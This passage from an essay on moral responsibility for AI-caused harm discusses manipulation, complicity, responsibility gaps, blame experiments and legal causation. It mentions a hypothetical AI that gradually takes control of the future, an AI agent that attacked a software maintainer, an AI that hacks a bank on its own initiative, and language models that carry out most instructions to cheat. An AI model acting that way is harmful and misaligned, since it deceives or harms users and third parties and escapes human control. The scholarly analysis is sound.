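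Derk Pereboom supports the argument with four versions of a murder by a man called Plum. In one, neuroscientists control Plum's thinking with a radio-like device and press a button just before he starts to reason about the killing. In another, they programmed him at the start of his life to weigh reasons selfishly. In a third, his family and community trained him to think that way, and in the last he is an ordinary person in a world where the past determines everything. Plum meets the compatibilist's conditions for responsibility each time. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between one version and the next, so if Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button, he isn't responsible in the last version either. In Alfred Mele's version, nobody interferes during the person's life. A goddess creates a fertilized egg in a world where the past determines everything, knowing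 that it will grow into someone who does what she wants years later.

Some compatibilists, such as John Martin Fischer, look for a difference between manipulated people and ordinary ones. A man whose thoughts depend on someone else pressing a button, for instance, may hardly count as an agent. Pereboom answers by adjusting his cases so that Plum meets the extra conditions too. Michael McKenna prefers what he calls a hard-line reply. He argues that if the manipulated Plum meets every condition, nobody has shown that Plum is less free or responsible than the rest of us. This seems odd when Plum has a device in his head, but much less odd when he had a strict upbringing, since everyone gets their first values from somewhere.

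None of these positions implies that Bob's choice was somebody else's merely because he consulted an AI system. For McKenna, the choice is still Bob's if he understands his reasons, stands by them and would change his mind for better ones. For Pereboom, Bob isn't responsible in the relevant sense, but neither is a man who decided without advice, so the AI system makes no difference. On Fischer's approach, the answer would depend on how the advice worked. Eight rounds of conversation are very different from a device in the head. Twenty years of daily advice from a system that quietly taught Bob never to think about other people would be much closer to Plum's upbringing, and would give Bob a better claim that the choice wasn't his.

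Mele's goddess is also a useful comparison for the MJ Rathbun case. The goddess planned the act, so it carries out her purpose, whatever we think of the person who performs it. An operator would be in her position if they had written the personality file to produce attacks on maintainers, but not if they had written a few swaggering lines and let the agent edit the rest, even though those lines helped to cause the attack.

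Accepting McKenna's view of Bob doesn't excuse whoever influenced him. Suppose the company that sells the business system also supplies the assistant Bob consults, and has trained it to praise the purchase. Bob's decision can be his own and still be the one the company planned for, just as Plum's act can be his own and still be what the neuroscientists wanted.

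## Joint action and moral responsibility

Grace wrote that Bob and the AI system chose the ruined future together. If that is literally true, the two were partners, and partners in a wrong are usually each responsible for all of it. If two people plan a bank robbery together, both are responsible for it, even if one only drives the car. If Bob and the system didn't literally choose together, his responsibility must have another basis, such as knowingly contributing to a harm.

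### What acting together requires

The philosopher John Searle compared two cases in which people in a park run to the same shelter. In the first, they run because it has started to rain. In the second, they are dancers, and running to the shelter is part of their performance. Only the dancers are acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains that Searle traced the difference to what the runners intend.

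Michael Bratman developed an influential account of the intentions involved. On his account, two people share an intention to do something if they meet three conditions:

- Each intends that they do it together.
- Each intends to do it because of the other's intention as well as their own, and by way of plans that mesh, meaning that both plans can succeed at once.
- All of this is common knowledge, so each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

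Two people who both intend to paint a house don't share an intention if one insists on painting it all green and the other all purple. Plans that match by luck aren't enough either, because each person has to be willing to adjust if the plans conflict.

Whether Bob and his system meet these conditions depends on what they are supposed to be doing together.

| Condition | Running a successful business | Giving AI systems control of the future |
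|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they do it together | Plausibly, since Bob wants profits and the system wants nominal success | No, because Bob only foresees it |
| Each intends their plans to mesh | Plausibly, as long as the system adjusts to Bob's instructions | No, because Bob has no plans for the takeover |
| Both conditions are common knowledge | Unclear, since Grace doesn't say what the system knows about Bob | No, because there is no shared intention to know about |

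One way to test whether someone intends a project to succeed is to ask what they would do if it began to fail. If the firm lost its customers, Bob and the system would both look for new ones, but Bob would do nothing to rescue a stalled takeover. So even if Bob and the system run the business jointly, they do not jointly carry out the takeover that ruins the future.

Bratman might not apply his account even to the business, because Bob gives his system orders. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) limits the account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. It covers two people singing a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro extended the account to groups with a boss, but he still required a shared intention, so the verdict on the takeover stays the same.

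The system's motives also raise doubt about whether it and Bob are acting jointly. People can act together for incompatible reasons, as when legislators from rival parties pass a law while rejecting each other's grounds for it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an overly manipulative motive, such as joining in to get better control of a partner, may mean the activity isn't really shared. If the system serves Bob in order to gather resources that it will later use against human interests, the two don't seem to be partners.

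Searle described business-school graduates who have all learned that the selfish pursuit of profit benefits everyone through the market. Each sets out to get rich and, by doing so, to play a part in helping humanity. Searle held that they are not helping humanity together, because they have no cooperative attitude towards one another. Bob expects his pursuit of profit to do harm instead of good, but his attitude is no more cooperative than theirs.

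Some philosophers think people can do things together without intending to. Their example is severe environmental damage, which many people cause as a side effect of separate projects. If these philosophers are right, Bob, the other owners and the AI systems could have ruined the future together in the same way, but "together" would then mean little more than that they all contributed.

### Whether Bob and the system form a group agent

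A group can sometimes count as an agent itself, with beliefs and aims that differ from its members'. According to Christian List and Philip Pettit, any agent, whether a person, a machine or a group, must represent how things are, have goals for how things should be, and be able to act on its surroundings when the two don't match. These conditions are easy to meet, even for a simple robot. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, cites Pettit's example of one that wanders around a room and puts objects of a certain shape into a bucket.

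The harder question is whether a group has a mind of its own. Pettit argues that some groups do, starting from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three colleagues agree to take a train only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough.

| | Safe enough? | Quick enough? | Scenic enough? | Take the train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First colleague | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Second colleague | No | Yes | Yes | No |
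| Third colleague | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose the members of a group agree to take a train only if it passes three tests. For each test, a majority thinks the train passes, but every member thinks it fails at least one. If they vote on the train itself, they reject it unanimously. If they let the majority's answers to the three tests decide, they take a train that none of them thinks they should take. Pettit argues that a group that consistently decides in the second way has judgments of its own. A critic can reply that the members all want the group to be consistent, and that this wish explains the group's behaviour without a group mind.

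Bob and the system can't have chosen the purchase as a group agent, because the pair didn't exist until Bob made the purchase. After that, Bob's company is a better candidate. It has targets and records and acts on them, and combining Bob's decisions with the system's forecasts could produce policies that neither would have chosen alone. But if one member's attitudes explain everything a group does, there is no reason to think the group has a mind of its own. As the system takes over more of the decisions, its attitudes explain more of what the company does, and the case for treating the company as a separate agent weakens.

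A member of a group agent need not share its aims. During the space race, an American physics student could live on government research money without caring whether the United States beat the Soviet Union. Even if a whole economy of firms and AI systems somehow counted as one agent bent on a takeover, Bob could belong to it and care only about his own firm.

### Trade and complicity

Trade is a weaker relation than partnership, since each side pursues its own ends and needs the other only for the exchange. Bob trades with the makers of the AI system, and the system is what they trade. Bob and the makers all intend the sale, agree on a price and a delivery date, and know this. By Bratman's conditions, they carry out the sale together.

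A shared intention to make a sale is not a shared intention to ruin the future, so Bob's responsibility for the ruin needs another basis. One candidate is complicity, which means contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discussed the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would still have burned if any one crew had been absent. Kutz held that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, regardless of how much difference their own part makes. They need only intend to do their part, so someone who assembles bombs purely for the wages is still taking part.

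Kutz's principle answers Bob's excuse that his rivals would have bought the systems anyway, but it doesn't quite fit what Bob did. A bomber crew knows it is carrying out part of a raid, whereas Bob is only buying software, and nobody has given him a part in a takeover. Kutz treated harms such as pollution, where people act separately, as a harder case. His principle applies more directly to the engineers, who know they are contributing to their company's product.

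In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin count someone as complicit if they voluntarily contribute to another's wrongdoing and know, or should know, that they are doing so. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes complicity worse but isn't necessary. Blame also depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the contribution matters to it, and how freely and knowingly the contributor acts. One of their main cases is the camps for Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide. Some of the killers controlled the camps and diverted supplies, so aid workers helped the killers even though they loathed them.

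Bob does badly by most of these standards. The wrong could hardly be worse, and he contributes to it freely and, by the end of Grace's story, knowingly. His contribution is large if he is the only possible buyer and small if there are thousands. The one point in his favour is that he doesn't share the system's purpose. But the aid workers didn't share the killers' purpose either, and they had a better reason to contribute than Bob's profits, because they were feeding starving people.

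It is hard to call Bob an accomplice of the AI system, because an accomplice is someone who helps a wrongdoer. Nyholm describes an adult and a small child who rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but we would hold the adult responsible, because the child isn't yet able to answer for such an act. It would be odd to say that the adult merely helped with the child's crime.

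If the AI system is incapable of moral wrongdoing, Bob is not its accomplice. He is more like someone who releases a dangerous animal, knowing what it will do. That hardly makes him less blameworthy, and even in law the difference between helpers and main offenders can be slight. An English statute of 1861 lets courts punish them alike, and Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, argues for abolishing accomplice liability. Bob can still be complicit with the makers and the other owners, who are capable of doing wrong.

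### The responsibility gap

This treatment of Bob assumes that when an AI system causes harm, some person is responsible for it. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this is not always so. To be responsible for an outcome, a person needs enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. We normally hold the operator responsible for what a machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer when it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer, because nobody expects candles to explode.

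Learning machines don't fit this arrangement, because they change after they leave the factory. Matthias imagined an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that discovers it can save battery power by galloping and then runs into a child. Neither the parents nor the manufacturer had instructed it to gallop. Better testing wouldn't fully solve the problem, since a machine that learns by trial and error while in use is bound to make some errors. Matthias concluded that in a growing number of cases nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible. He called this the responsibility gap and thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up the machines.

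Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. In the case that *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* recounts, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It makes no targeting error. Had a person done this, there would be a trial for a war crime. Sparrow considered three possible defendants:

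- The designers built the aircraft to make its own decisions, so they could not fully predict or control what it would do.
- The commanding officer sent it out, but the officer's orders did not determine its choice of target.
- The aircraft made the choice, but it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons. He and Matthias found much the same gap in responsibility but drew opposite practical lessons from it.

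Unlike the parents of the injured child, who had no idea that the robot would gallop, Bob knows what will follow from his purchase. He loses control over what the AI systems do in later centuries, but he has full control over whether to give that control up. We blame drunk drivers for crashes they were in no state to prevent, because they chose to drink and drive. Bob can likewise be responsible for the takeover because he chose to buy. If Bob did not know what would happen but the makers did, the same reasoning applies to their decision to sell. A responsibility gap remains only if nobody knew or ought to have known what would happen.

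### Replies to the gap

Nyholm thinks worries about a responsibility gap are mostly misplaced. He points out that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse anyone, since someone who chooses to use a dangerous device run by a random-number generator is responsible for the harm it does. A machine would have to act independently of people to create a gap, and today's machines generally don't. People set their goals, watch their performance, and can stop or update them. Nyholm calls this a collaboration in which humans supervise.

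It is hard to decide which humans are responsible, and two companies answered differently after crashes in 2016. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, Google accepted some of the responsibility. When a man died because his Tesla, in autopilot mode, failed to detect a truck, Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who broadly understands how it works.

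These questions also help assign responsibility for what AI agents do. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer, could have switched it off and had kept any single model company from seeing everything it did. The operator is therefore the obvious person to hold responsible, even if nobody ever learns who wrote the combative lines in the agent's personality file. In the Mythos 5 test, the UK AI Security Institute could stop the agents but had no dedicated monitoring in place. On Nyholm's approach, this is a failure by the supervisor and leaves no gap in responsibility.

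Such machines are probably not collaborators. To do its job, a self-driving car needs only the goal of reaching an address, and its passenger needs only the goal of getting home. Neither has to intend that they travel there together, which Bratman's first condition would require. Nyholm's conclusion can still hold without collaboration, because people are already responsible for how they use tools, and also for how they use guard dogs, which are agents.

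Nyholm accepts that real responsibility gaps could appear if people lost control of advanced machines. This happens in Grace's story, so his argument applies to Bob's early years with the system but not to the centuries after. Any blame Bob bears for the later harms must come from his decision to give up control.

Other philosophers, including Daniel Tigard in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, deny that there is a gap even when nobody is supervising. Part of his reasoning, in a passage quoted in *Find the Gap*, is that we often hold people to account to help them learn and to discourage further harm, and not necessarily because they deserve to suffer. *Find the Gap* therefore directs demands for accountability at the people who design and use a system, since they can understand moral reasons and do better next time. This works for the robot dog, whose manufacturer can limit its speed.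 It works less well for a ruined future, when Bob will have been dead for centuries and nobody will get another chance, so this kind of accountability would have to begin at the sale.

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) also reject the idea of a responsibility gap. They argue that a harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. In their view, the real problem is whether people build machines with an acceptable level of risk. A more recent chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), also denies that autonomous AI creates such a gap.

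In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne reports that Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denies that these need be a problem. Champagne replies that a gap that isn't a problem makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This seems too quick, because a calamity is terrible by definition, while a missing culprit is only as bad as what we lose by not having one. If a robot dog injures someone, but the victim recovers, the family gets compensation and the manufacturer fixes the software, the absence of anyone to blame may not matter much. John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome.

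Part of the dispute comes from different uses of the word "responsible". *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* notes that Sparrow mainly asks who can deserve punishment, while others ask who must explain and justify what they did. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

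Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates too many responsible people, whereas Matthias saw too few. Kiener starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to say it had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened, even if he can only say that he took every care and it wasn't enough. Kiener holds that people are answerable in this way if they cause a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, whether or not they were at fault.

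When a self-driving vehicle kills someone, the software engineers, testers, regulators and user may all meet these conditions. A small contribution may weaken the duty to answer, but doesn't remove it. Bob, the makers and the legislators would all owe an answer too, if each had an obligation to guard against the disaster. But since Kiener's standard includes people who took every precaution, we need to consider blame to judge whether Bob did anything worse than a careful engineer whose product failed.

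An organization is sometimes easier to blame than anyone in it. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry found failings throughout the company, but the manslaughter case against seven employees failed. Pettit uses the disaster to argue that we should hold group agents responsible as well as individuals. The company that sells Bob his system could be to blame in the same way, even if no engineer there knew enough to be at fault.

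### Why blame is not a fixed sum

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, whom Kiener quotes, says that responsibility is not a pie that gets divided into smaller slices as more people join in. On this view, giving an AI system 70% of the blame for a disaster does not mean the people involved must get the other 30%.

Suppose two assassins shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. It is much more plausible that each is fully, though not solely, to blame for his death than that they share a fixed amount of blame. If they shared a fixed amount, each would deserve half of what a lone killer deserves, and a murderer could halve his guilt by recruiting a second killer. Each man fired a deadly shot at someone he meant to kill, and the other's presence doesn't excuse that.

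Now suppose the victim was unusually tough and it took both bullets to kill him. This is closer to the case of one Bob and one AI system, where both were necessary for the disaster. Philosophers disagree about whether each assassin is now less responsible. If causing something means supplying the energy that brings it about, each man supplied only part of what the killing required. If it means making a difference, each man now made a greater difference, since the victim would have lived without his shot. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility follows the second idea, giving each assassin 1/2 when either bullet is enough and 1 when it takes both.

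Kiener accepts that a person's share in causing a harm can affect how responsible they are, but maintains that each assassin is responsible for the whole death, because a death cannot be divided into parts.

Even if needing a second bullet does reduce the first assassin's responsibility, the second assassin's guilt is not the reason. If the second bullet had come from a rifle that fell off a shelf and went off by accident, the first assassin would still have fired the same shot, with the same purpose, and contributed just as much to the death. He would be exactly as responsible, although he would have nobody to share the blame with. Kiener relies here on Alex Kaiserman's general principle that how responsible someone is for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relations between them.

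We can make the same substitution in Bob's case. Suppose he buys a mindless industrial process that will make his firm rich but consume everything else in three hundred years. Nobody would assign any of the blame to the process. If we replace the process with an AI system that has its own aims and does the same damage, Bob's choice, reasons and expectations stay the same. Proving that the system was wicked would therefore not help his defence.

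The system's conduct can reduce the person's blame if it affects what he knows or how freely he decides. A system that hid its plans from him would give him an excuse, and one that threatened him might give him a partial one. But the excuse would be his ignorance or fear, whether or not the system was to blame for causing it.

Some calculations do treat fault as a fixed sum. Compensation payments, for example, normally have to add up to what the victim lost. Friedenberg and Halpern's method for the overfishing villagers also divides a group's score among its members. If the group's score is 0.8, a hundred identical fishermen get 0.008 each, and a thousand would get 0.0008 each. A man who knowingly overfishes is not ten times less guilty because his village is ten times larger, though the method may still be a sensible way to divide a bill for restocking the lake.

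### When one party cannot be blamed

If blame is not a fixed total to be divided, a person does not become more to blame because an AI system cannot be blamed. Whether Bob is to blame depends on what he knew and did, whatever we decide about the system.

| | The system is capable of blame | The system is not capable of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Bob knew what would happen | Bob and the system are both to blame | Bob is to blame, just as much as if the system were too |
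| The system deceived Bob, who had no reason to suspect it | The system is to blame and Bob is not | Neither is to blame, though the makers may be |

Only the last cell could contain a responsibility gap, and only if the makers and regulators also took proper care. Danaher warned that when a robot does harm, people will want to punish someone and may find no suitable target. But punishing Bob because he is the only human available would be unjust, for the same reason that it would be unjust to double an assassin's sentence because a faulty rifle contributed to the killing.

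The total blame can therefore be smaller when an AI system takes the place of a human wrongdoer, even though the harm is the same. If Bob had knowingly hired a ruthless human manager to do what the system does, both of them would be to blame. If the system can't be blamed, only Bob is to blame, and he deserves no less blame than if he had hired the manager.

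## How people divide blame between a user and an AI system

Psychologists have run experiments on how ordinary people assign blame when a person and an AI system both contribute to a harm. Participants often blamed the person less when someone or something else was also at fault, although that alone should not reduce the person's blame unless the total is fixed. How much they blamed the person depended heavily on what else was in the story.

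### The stolen bank money

In February 2026, researchers published five online experiments in which people in Britain and the United States read about a widely used AI system that hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. Participants rated the AI and a user called Henry Brown from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved, how well each could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely the losses would have been without each of them.

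In the first study, Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided by itself to hack the bank. Participants rated the AI's causality at 80.4 and Brown's at 42.2. The second study varied how much Brown had asked for. In the third, the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking.

| Story | Brown: causality | Brown: blame | AI: causality | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
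| Brown orders the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 87 | 62 | 47 |
| Brown asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 50 | 80 | 74 |
| Brown only mentions his political plans, and the AI hacks the bank to gain influence | 48 | 49 | 78 | 73 |
| The AI orders Brown to hack the bank | 84 | 87 | 56 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money, and Brown chooses to hack | 93 | 94 | 27 | 26 |

When one party ordered the crime and the other carried it out, participants put most of the blame on the human in either role. The researchers attribute this to autonomy, since an AI that follows an order seems to have little choice, while a person can refuse the same order. When only one party chose the crime, participants mainly blamed that party, but they were harsher on a human who chose it (94) than on an AI (74).

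These causality ratings differ from but-for judgments. When Brown ordered the hack, participants thought the losses were about equally unlikely without him (24) and without the AI (22), yet they rated him 20 points higher than the AI as a cause. They seem to have used the word "cause" partly to express who was at fault.

In the third story, Brown asked for nothing and told the AI only about his ambitions, but participants blamed him as much as when he had asked it for money. This is odd, because it is hard to see what he did wrong. Participants also disagreed a lot. The standard deviation was about 35 points, so many must have rated him far below the average of 49 and many others far above it.

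About 160 people took part in each of the last four studies, though some of the reported numbers are slightly inconsistent. For the third study, the researchers list groups of 78 and 82, but some of their statistical tests imply groups of 82 and 86. For the fifth, they recruited 160 people and apparently analysed 161. Errors this small are unlikely to explain differences of 20 to 70 points.

### Adding a developer and splitting the AI

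The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In one version, Brown ordered the hack, and the developer knew from testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, Brown asked only for money, and the developer had failed to test the system properly.

| | Brown's blame | The AI's blame | The developer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
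| Brown orders the hack, and the developer knew of the danger | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Brown asks for money, and the developer did not test properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants blamed the developer about equally whether it had ignored a known danger or failed to look for one. The two versions differ in what Brown did as well as in the developer's state of mind, so the similar blame may not mean that participants cared little about the difference between recklessness and negligence.

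In the version where Brown asked only for money, adding the developer cut Brown's blame from 50 to 36 and left the AI's roughly unchanged. Yet Brown behaved worse in the three-party case, where he went shopping and left the AI unsupervised. Participants may have reasoned that he was entitled to expect a properly tested product, which would be a sensible reason to blame him less. Total blame rose from about 123 points for two parties to 187 for three, so participants weren't dividing up a fixed amount.

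The fifth study left out the developer and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and an agentic tool that carried it out. This made little difference when Brown had ordered the crime. When he had asked only for money, his blame fell from 50 to 28 and his causality rating from 51 to 25. Participants rated the tool (78) as more of a cause than the language model (69), perhaps because the tool was closer to the theft.

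This result is harder to justify than the effect of adding a developer. Brown made the same request and the same kind of system committed the same crime, so describing the software more fully gives him no new excuse. The two groups of participants were in separate studies and may have differed in other ways, but a drop of more than 20 points is large.

### Shared mistakes in automated cars

Earlier research on automated cars found a different pattern. Awad and Levine (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car shared by a human driver and a machine driver killed a pedestrian. One driver steered and the other was supposed to step in if something went wrong. The machine steered in some cases, as in Tesla's Autopilot, and supervised in others, as in Toyota's Guardian.

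When the first driver was on a safe course and the second swerved into the pedestrian, participants blamed the second driver, whether human or machine. When the first driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, they blamed the human more than the machine. The machine also got less blame for the same mistake when it shared the car with a human than with another machine. As the first driver, it received an average blame rating of 57 when a human was supervising and 68 when another machine was.

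Awad and Levine concluded that juries might be too easy on manufacturers, and that governments may need to set safety standards. The size of the effect makes this less persuasive. In the first two studies, the human driver scored about 17 points higher than the machine. In a later study that presented the crashes as newspaper articles, the gap was 11 points. When they repeated that study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was 2.6 points, which was still statistically reliable but which a jury would hardly notice.

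Newer experiments found that blame depends less on whether the wrongdoer is human. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, asked 628 people about driving, medical and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and blamed humans and machines equally for doing so. In the third study, the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. In the earlier car experiments, the human and the machine supervised each other, which may explain part of the difference in results. People may also have become more used to machines that make decisions.

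### Choosing a harm without stating it

In the bank stories, Brown's blame fell from 87 to 50 when he asked for money without mentioning a crime. That leniency would be misplaced if people give vague instructions to get a dishonest result without asking for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether vague instructions make people more willing to cheat.

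Participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one US cent for every point they reported, so they could make money by exaggerating. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others instructed a simple program to report for them. Of these, about 75% were honest when they specified what the program should report for each roll, 50% when they chose examples to train it on, and about 15% when they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The results were similar in a first study of 597 people, who had to use the method they were given, and a second of 801, who could choose to report the rolls themselves.

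The 15% figure may partly reflect random choices. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who picked a setting at random would have counted as a cheat 86% of the time. But Köbis and colleagues got the same main results when they measured how much participants exaggerated, so random choices can't be the whole explanation.

*Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, notes that stealing something from a shop yourself feels different from sending a drone to steal it. But the vagueness of the instruction seems to matter more than the use of a machine. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for cheating, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a second game, participants had to declare income for a tax that went to the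 Red Cross. They asked machines to declare 83% of the income and humans 85%.

Human assistants and language models differed more in how often they obeyed. Human assistants carried out roughly 25–40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by complying. Language models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the dice game. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Much newer systems have since replaced them, so these rates may not hold today. An explicit ban on false reports, added to the end of the user's instruction, reduced cheating the most.

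In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues let half of 788 people preview what the program would report at each setting of the dial. Those people used the preview and predicted their earnings more accurately, but they asked for just as much cheating, with an average setting of 4.3 out of 7 compared with 4.1 without the preview. This suggests that people don't use the dial because they are unsure exactly what the machine will do and would rather not find out.

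Changing the labels did lead participants to choose more honest settings. When the ends of the dial read "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", the average setting fell from 4.8 to 3.6. The most common choice switched from the most dishonest setting to the honest one, though 20% still chose maximum cheating. Many participants apparently could accept a dishonest result they fully understood as long as nobody called it that. Similarly, explaining to Bob what his system will do over the next few centuries might deter him less than making him press a button marked "ruin the future". But the dice players stood to gain only a few pence, and no identifiable person lost anything.

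Delegating to an AI may not reduce the blame a person gets from others. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026), 300 observers could pay to report a dishonest instruction. Reporting it cancelled the cheat's gain and gave the money to a charity. Observers reported worse instructions more often, whether a human or an AI had received them. An older laboratory experiment, *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), found that people escaped punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. The results may differ because observers in the newer experiment were judging the instruction itself.

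### Intuitions and fault

These experiments can help predict how juries, voters and newspaper readers will react to an AI disaster, but they can't establish who is at fault, because most people could be wrong about that. Philosophers use intuitions about imagined cases, such as the two assassins whose bullets hit the same man, as evidence. But an intuition is poor evidence if it changes with details that shouldn't matter. This seems to happen when people assign the user nearly half as much blame because the AI is described as two components.

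In the bank experiments, participants still held people responsible even when the AI had chosen the crime. The researchers say this runs counter to the idea of a responsibility gap. But Matthias asked whom we could *justly* hold responsible, and the experiments don't answer that question. A gap could exist even if people always find someone to blame, and their always doing so may be a sign that they are blaming the wrong person.

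People can also excuse someone they ought to blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment with 307 people from the United States, Japan and Germany, based on Sparrow's case of the bombed soldiers. A general ordered an attack on a factory, and the pilot was a human in one version and an AI system in the other. Participants were quite willing to hold the AI system morally responsible, and they partly excused the general. If an AI system can't deserve blame, they were shifting blame away from a human who could.

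### Users who knowingly accept a harm

None of these experiments reproduces Bob's case, in which a person knowingly accepts a harm and an AI system brings it about for reasons of its own, but several include one of those two elements.

| Experiment | The person | The machine |
|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack | Wanted the theft | Followed his order |
| Brown mentions his political plans | Gave no sign of expecting a theft | Pursued influence for itself |
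| The developer releases a dangerous AI | Knew of the danger and put speed to market first | Followed the user's order |
| The dial with a preview | Could see exactly what the program would report | Followed the setting |
| The autonomous aircraft | Ordered an attack on a factory | Chose its own target |

The developer is most like Bob, since it accepted a danger to others for commercial gain. Participants gave it a blame score of 78, ten points lower than the user who wanted the theft. That fits the traditional view that aiming at a harm is worse than accepting it. However, the developer knew only that its AI could suggest attacks on banks, while Bob knows what will happen.

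Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave each of 300 adults one of three stories about a legal decision made with the help of AI. The stories differed in what the AI did, how much authority the person had and whether the person could intervene. Because these all varied together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one of them. It also doesn't cover a user who accepts a harm for private gain.

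A direct test would use four versions of Bob's story, varying whether Bob knows what will happen and whether the system has aims of its own or is a mindless process that does the same damage. If participants blamed a fully informed Bob less when the system had its own aims, they would be reducing his blame because he had an accomplice.

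## How the law divides liability for harm with human and AI causes

Compensation, unlike blame, has to add up to a fixed sum, and judges and juries use several tests to decide who pays it. They first ask who factually caused the harm, usually by applying the but-for test. Because far too many people meet that test, they also ask whether someone else's free choice broke the causal chain, whether a product's maker should have foreseen how people would use it, and how much of the fault each party bears.

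### A free choice that breaks the causal chain

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote the classic study of the subject, *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, he caused the fire. If the flames were dying when a stranger deliberately poured petrol on them, the stranger caused it. The but-for test doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the forest would have survived without the breeze or the petrol. Hart and Honoré argue that people trace a harm back through natural events but stop at a free, deliberate and informed human act. An act doesn't count as one if the person was under threat, badly mistaken about the facts, very young or too ill to be in control.

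Bob's purchase qualifies, since nobody forces him and he knows what will follow. The makers of his system could argue that his choice broke the causal chain between their sale and the ruined future. Bob might likewise argue that the AI systems broke the chain by making their own decisions for centuries after he bought one. But Hart and Honoré were writing about human acts. A court would reject Bob's argument if it saw the systems as a natural force, like the breeze, but might accept it if it saw them as agents, like the stranger with petrol.

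Even a free choice by the person who acts last doesn't always relieve an earlier party of liability. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a man whom the police knew to be at risk died by suicide in their custody. A doctor had found no mental disorder, and the police argued that his own decision had caused his death. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this argument because the police had failed to protect him from that very decision. It halved the damages, however, because he shared responsibility. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a man developed severe depression after a factory accident and died by suicide almost six years later. The Lords held his employer liable for the death and made no deduction, since the depression had impaired his judgment. The freedom of a person's choice can therefore affect both whether a defendant pays and how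 much.

OpenAI has defended itself in suits over violence by pointing to the choices of others. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company asked a Florida federal court in October to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that AI chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. Because a planned shooting is highly deliberate, the plaintiffs probably need to show that OpenAI had a duty like that of the police in *Reeves*. OpenAI has argued against one such duty in suits over a Canadian mass shooting. According to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026), the company claims it should not be held to the standard for psychotherapists, who may have to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats.

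### Foreseeable misuse

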